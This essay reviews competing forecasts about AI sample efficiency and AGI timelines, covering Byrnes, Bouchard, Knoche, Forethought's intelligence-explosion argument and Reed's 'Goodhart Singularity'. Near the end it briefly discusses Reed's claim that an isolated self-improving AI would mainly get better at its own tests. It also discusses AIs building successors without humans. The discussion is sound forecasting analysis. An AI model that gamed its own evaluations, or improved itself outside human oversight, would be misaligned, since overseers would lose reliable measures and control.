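The gaming computer forecast comes from Byrnes (2025), who argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. His evidence is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which has about 100 million similar repeating units. He thinks it runs a single learning algorithm that starts out more or less random and whose design is simple enough to fit in the genome. That design evolved on the African savannah, and humans later used it, unmodified, to invent farming, computers and rockets. He concludes that a far better algorithm exists and thinks researchers will eventually find it.

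His more radical guess is that one gaming graphics card would be enough to run AGI at human speed, and even to train it from scratch with a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. He had already estimated a 75% chance that a high-end gaming PC could run such a system in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023).

Training AGI quickly would probably take more than one card. A card only just fast enough to run a learner at human speed would need 18 years to process 18 years of experience. Byrnes expects training to take a couple of weeks, which would require about 470 such cards in parallel. At $2,000 each, they would cost under $1 million. He therefore expects that tens of thousands of groups could train AGI, and that knowing where all the giant data centres are would help governments only slightly. He guesses that AGI is 5 to 25 years away.

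Only Byrnes's claim that today's algorithms are missing something rests on sample efficiency, and it doesn't need a large gap. Even a tenfold gap would support it, if people and the best algorithm had the same upbringing and people then learned to drive with a tenth of the practice. His guess about hardware rests mainly on his estimate of how much computation a brain does. Because a learner can need very little data and still need a lot of compute, a millionfold gap wouldn't support that guess much better than a hundredfold one.

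A claim about an undiscovered algorithm is hard to refute, but some results would count against Byrnes's view. He says that a correct theory of the cortex would let researchers build a simulation that can do whatever people do. If that simulation needed a data centre, he would be wrong about the hardware. He also predicts that language models will never found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. If one did, AGI might not need the undiscovered algorithm.

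### A goal that nobody knows how to reach

Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, also thinks that current AI lacks something fundamental. The main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. It trained on 971,000 human games, then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach the top league. By Bouchard's estimate, even a professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have only 23 years of playing time, so AlphaStar played more than 2,500 times as much.

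Samuel Knoche, who wrote the LessWrong essay, estimates from AlphaStar's published settings that it played itself for only about 13,300 years. That would cut Bouchard's ratio to about 570. With a more realistic 10,000 hours of human practice, though, the same 13,300 years would give a ratio of nearly 12,000.

Bouchard gives five reasons why more data and compute can't make up for slow learning:

- Scaling up reinforcement learning by as much again as developers already have would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year.
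- Models can't learn from video the way they learn from text.
- Many skills leave few records. Therapists, for example, rarely record their sessions because of privacy.
- Most jobs keep changing, and models need too much data to keep up.
- Models generalise poorly even when they have plenty of data.

The third and fourth reasons depend on the size of the gap, since a model that needed no more therapy sessions than a trainee could probably get that many. The other three would still apply even if the gap were much smaller.

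In November 2025, Bouchard put the chance of AGI by the end of 2034 at well below 1 in 5,000. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, which Bouchard published the same month, lists data efficiency as one of six unsolved problems, alongside hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, generalisation and reliability. It also argues that nobody can guess whether AGI is 30 or 120 years away.

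These two statements are hard to reconcile. If AGI needed one discovery that was equally likely in any year, with even odds of it happening within 120 years, the chance in the first nine years would be about 5%. The lower forecast makes sense if the six problems are independent. If each had a 24% chance of being solved in nine years, the chance of solving all six would be 0.24⁶, or about 1 in 5,000. But one idea might solve several of them, and Byrnes expects something like that. How soon AGI arrives would then depend more on how many separate discoveries it needs than on the size of the gap.

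Some of Bouchard's evidence is out of date. Bouchard asked why language models had never produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field, and doubted that a million times more data and compute would change that. AI has since produced such ideas, including new mathematical proofs. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games are also hard to reconcile with Bouchard's claim that language models have made no progress on data efficiency or generalisation.

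But mathematical proofs are unusually easy to check, and the games were short and had fixed rules. Bouchard's stronger point is about adapting to a changing world. Bouchard would expect a person playing 100 games of StarCraft against the program over a month to find its weaknesses and overtake it. If a program kept learning from its opponent and stayed ahead with no more practice than the opponent had, that would be good evidence against the forecast.

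### Familiar methods at a price in compute

Knoche rejects both conclusions, attributing most of the gap to unfair comparisons, such as those between an educated person and a network that starts from nothing. Knoche also holds that researchers already know roughly how to close most of the rest, using learned models of the world, replay of old experience, synthetic data and continual learning. For example, Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds in the game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play. It practised inside its own simulation and never played the real game during training.

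Most of these methods save data by doing more computation on each example. Knoche therefore expects that closing the gap will take more compute than leading systems use now, and concludes that limits on compute will remain useful for governing AI. This applies mainly to training. A finished model might run on a gaming graphics card, though it probably couldn't improve itself much further there. Knoche also doesn't think models must learn from less data before they can automate work, since even a model that needs 100 times as much data as a person is easy to copy.

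The experiments with scarce text support the claim about compute, since the larger reductions in text required far more reading. Knoche's main example of a method that saves both text and compute was training on cellular automata, but it turned out not to save compute.

It is less certain that familiar methods can close most of the gap. A tenfold saving in data would be enough if fair comparisons showed that models need ten times as much data as people, but not if they showed that models need ten thousand times as much. The argument that compute limits AI progress assumes only that using less data will keep requiring more compute, whatever the size of the gap. A method that greatly reduced both would undermine that argument. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes such a method, but it is still only a hypothesis.

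Knoche doubts that anyone could train AGI with less than a thousand times the compute of the best gaming card. If that minimum were enough, the thousand cards would cost only about $2 million, and many companies could buy them without attracting attention. Limits on compute would work well only if training AGI continued to take something like the tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips that developers use today.

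### AI researchers and their own inventions

AI companies hope that AI will solve the problem. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees an over 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involvement (Clark, 2026, in *Automating AI Research*). Patel ends *The data black hole at the center of AI* by asking whether AIs that lack human sample efficiency can solve the remaining research problems, and leaves the answer to a later essay.

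*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that AIs can probably bring about a "software intelligence explosion", but more slowly than many forecasts assume. In such an explosion, AIs that do AI research improve AI faster and faster without needing many more chips. It would start at around the point where a company's AIs, working alone, could make as much research progress as its human researchers could without modern AI. The AIs would reach that point by being faster and more numerous than people, and would probably still need more data than people to learn anything new.

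AIs that invent new techniques could be worse at using them than at using techniques invented by humans, a problem Forethought calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models know the transformer, the network design behind most language models, from millions of posts, tutorials and programs. A technique that an AI invented last week would have no such literature, and a model that needs a lot of data wouldn't learn it well from one write-up. The AIs could write a large and varied set of examples for the next model to learn from, but that would take time and compute.

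Progress would also slow once training data was as good as the best human experts could make it. Developers can now pay a banker to show how to build a financial model, but a system better than any banker would have to generate better examples itself.

Forethought thinks progress would still accelerate, because these handicaps affect every step about equally. If three successive generations of AI would otherwise take 12, 8 and 5.3 months, slowing each by 50% makes them take 18, 12 and 8 months, and each is still a third shorter than the one before. Forethought would be surprised if the whole process took more than twice as long.

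This reasoning fails if the handicap grows quickly. If the multiplier rose from 1.5 to 2.25 and then to 3.375, every generation would take 18 months and progress wouldn't accelerate. Forethought expects better learning methods to remove the paradigm tax eventually, which is plausible. But later inventions will build on earlier ones that also lack a human literature, so the tax could rise before it falls.

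A larger gap in sample efficiency means a larger tax, because the AIs have to write more examples of each new idea. But the size of the gap doesn't determine whether the tax grows from one generation to the next. It also doesn't affect Forethought's argument that AI research won't run out of data because researchers can use the same data in every experiment. Forethought accepts that a shortage of compute could still stop the acceleration.

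Companies could measure this disadvantage by testing how well a model uses techniques published after its training data ends, compared with older ones of similar difficulty. If putting a single paper in the context were enough to make up the difference, the disadvantage would be small. That may already be true of simple techniques, since models can use new facts much more flexibly in context than after fine-tuning. If the disadvantage grew with each generation, Forethought's forecast of acceleration would be doubtful.

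### Skills with no records to learn from

An AI that excelled at AI research would still have to learn other jobs. Forethought expects that such an AI would already have found a learning method at least as sample-efficient as a person's. It also expects new learning methods to carry over to real work, just as the AlphaZero algorithm can learn either chess or Go even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. A thousand people in each job could then record their screens and wear cameras for four months, which would provide about 300 years of experience for each job.

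If a person needs a year to learn the job, 300 years of experience is enough for an AI that needs 300 times as much. The plan could therefore work without human-level sample efficiency, but not if AI needed 10,000 times as much experience as a person. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year, but acknowledges that companies may refuse to share their data.

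Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, had already argued that better sample efficiency won't be enough. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed expects an AI that improves itself in an isolated data centre to get better mainly at its own tests. For most jobs, the internet has advice and commentary but no record of anyone doing the work, so learning from it is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Even a hundredfold improvement in sample efficiency doesn't help when there are no relevant examples to learn from.

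Reed doesn't think simulations can fill the gap, because an isolated AI can't check them against reality. Even in programming, where checking is fairly easy, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a widely used test. Some information, such as which of two new products customers will prefer, doesn't exist until people act. Reed also doubts that isolated AIs could invent an excellent method of continual learning, because they would lack a varied set of real problems for comparing methods.

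Reed is right that no amount of sample efficiency can replace missing experience. But a new employee also starts with no experience of the firm. Once an AI is doing the job, it has some examples to learn from, and its sample efficiency helps determine whether it needs a week or several decades of experience. Reed's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI could master every job inside a data centre, but a weaker reason to think it would learn those jobs slowly once it started doing them.

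Slow feedback is a better reason. An investor may wait years to learn whether a decision was right, and a thousand cameras won't shorten the wait. Forethought's figure of four months is more believable for work whose results appear within days.

The two essays disagree most about whether a learning method developed on digital tasks would work elsewhere. Forethought suggests developing one on coding and mathematics, then trying it on World of Warcraft, accounting software and obscure government computer systems. Reed's view would look much stronger if the method's advantage disappeared on those tasks, but it would be hard to defend if an AI developed without such records learned a real job with about as much practice as a person.

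GPT-6 Astra's above-median score at Earthborne Rangers is weak evidence against Reed's view, since the model probably hadn't memorised good play. But the game has fixed rules and allows repeated attempts, whereas a negotiator may get only one chance.
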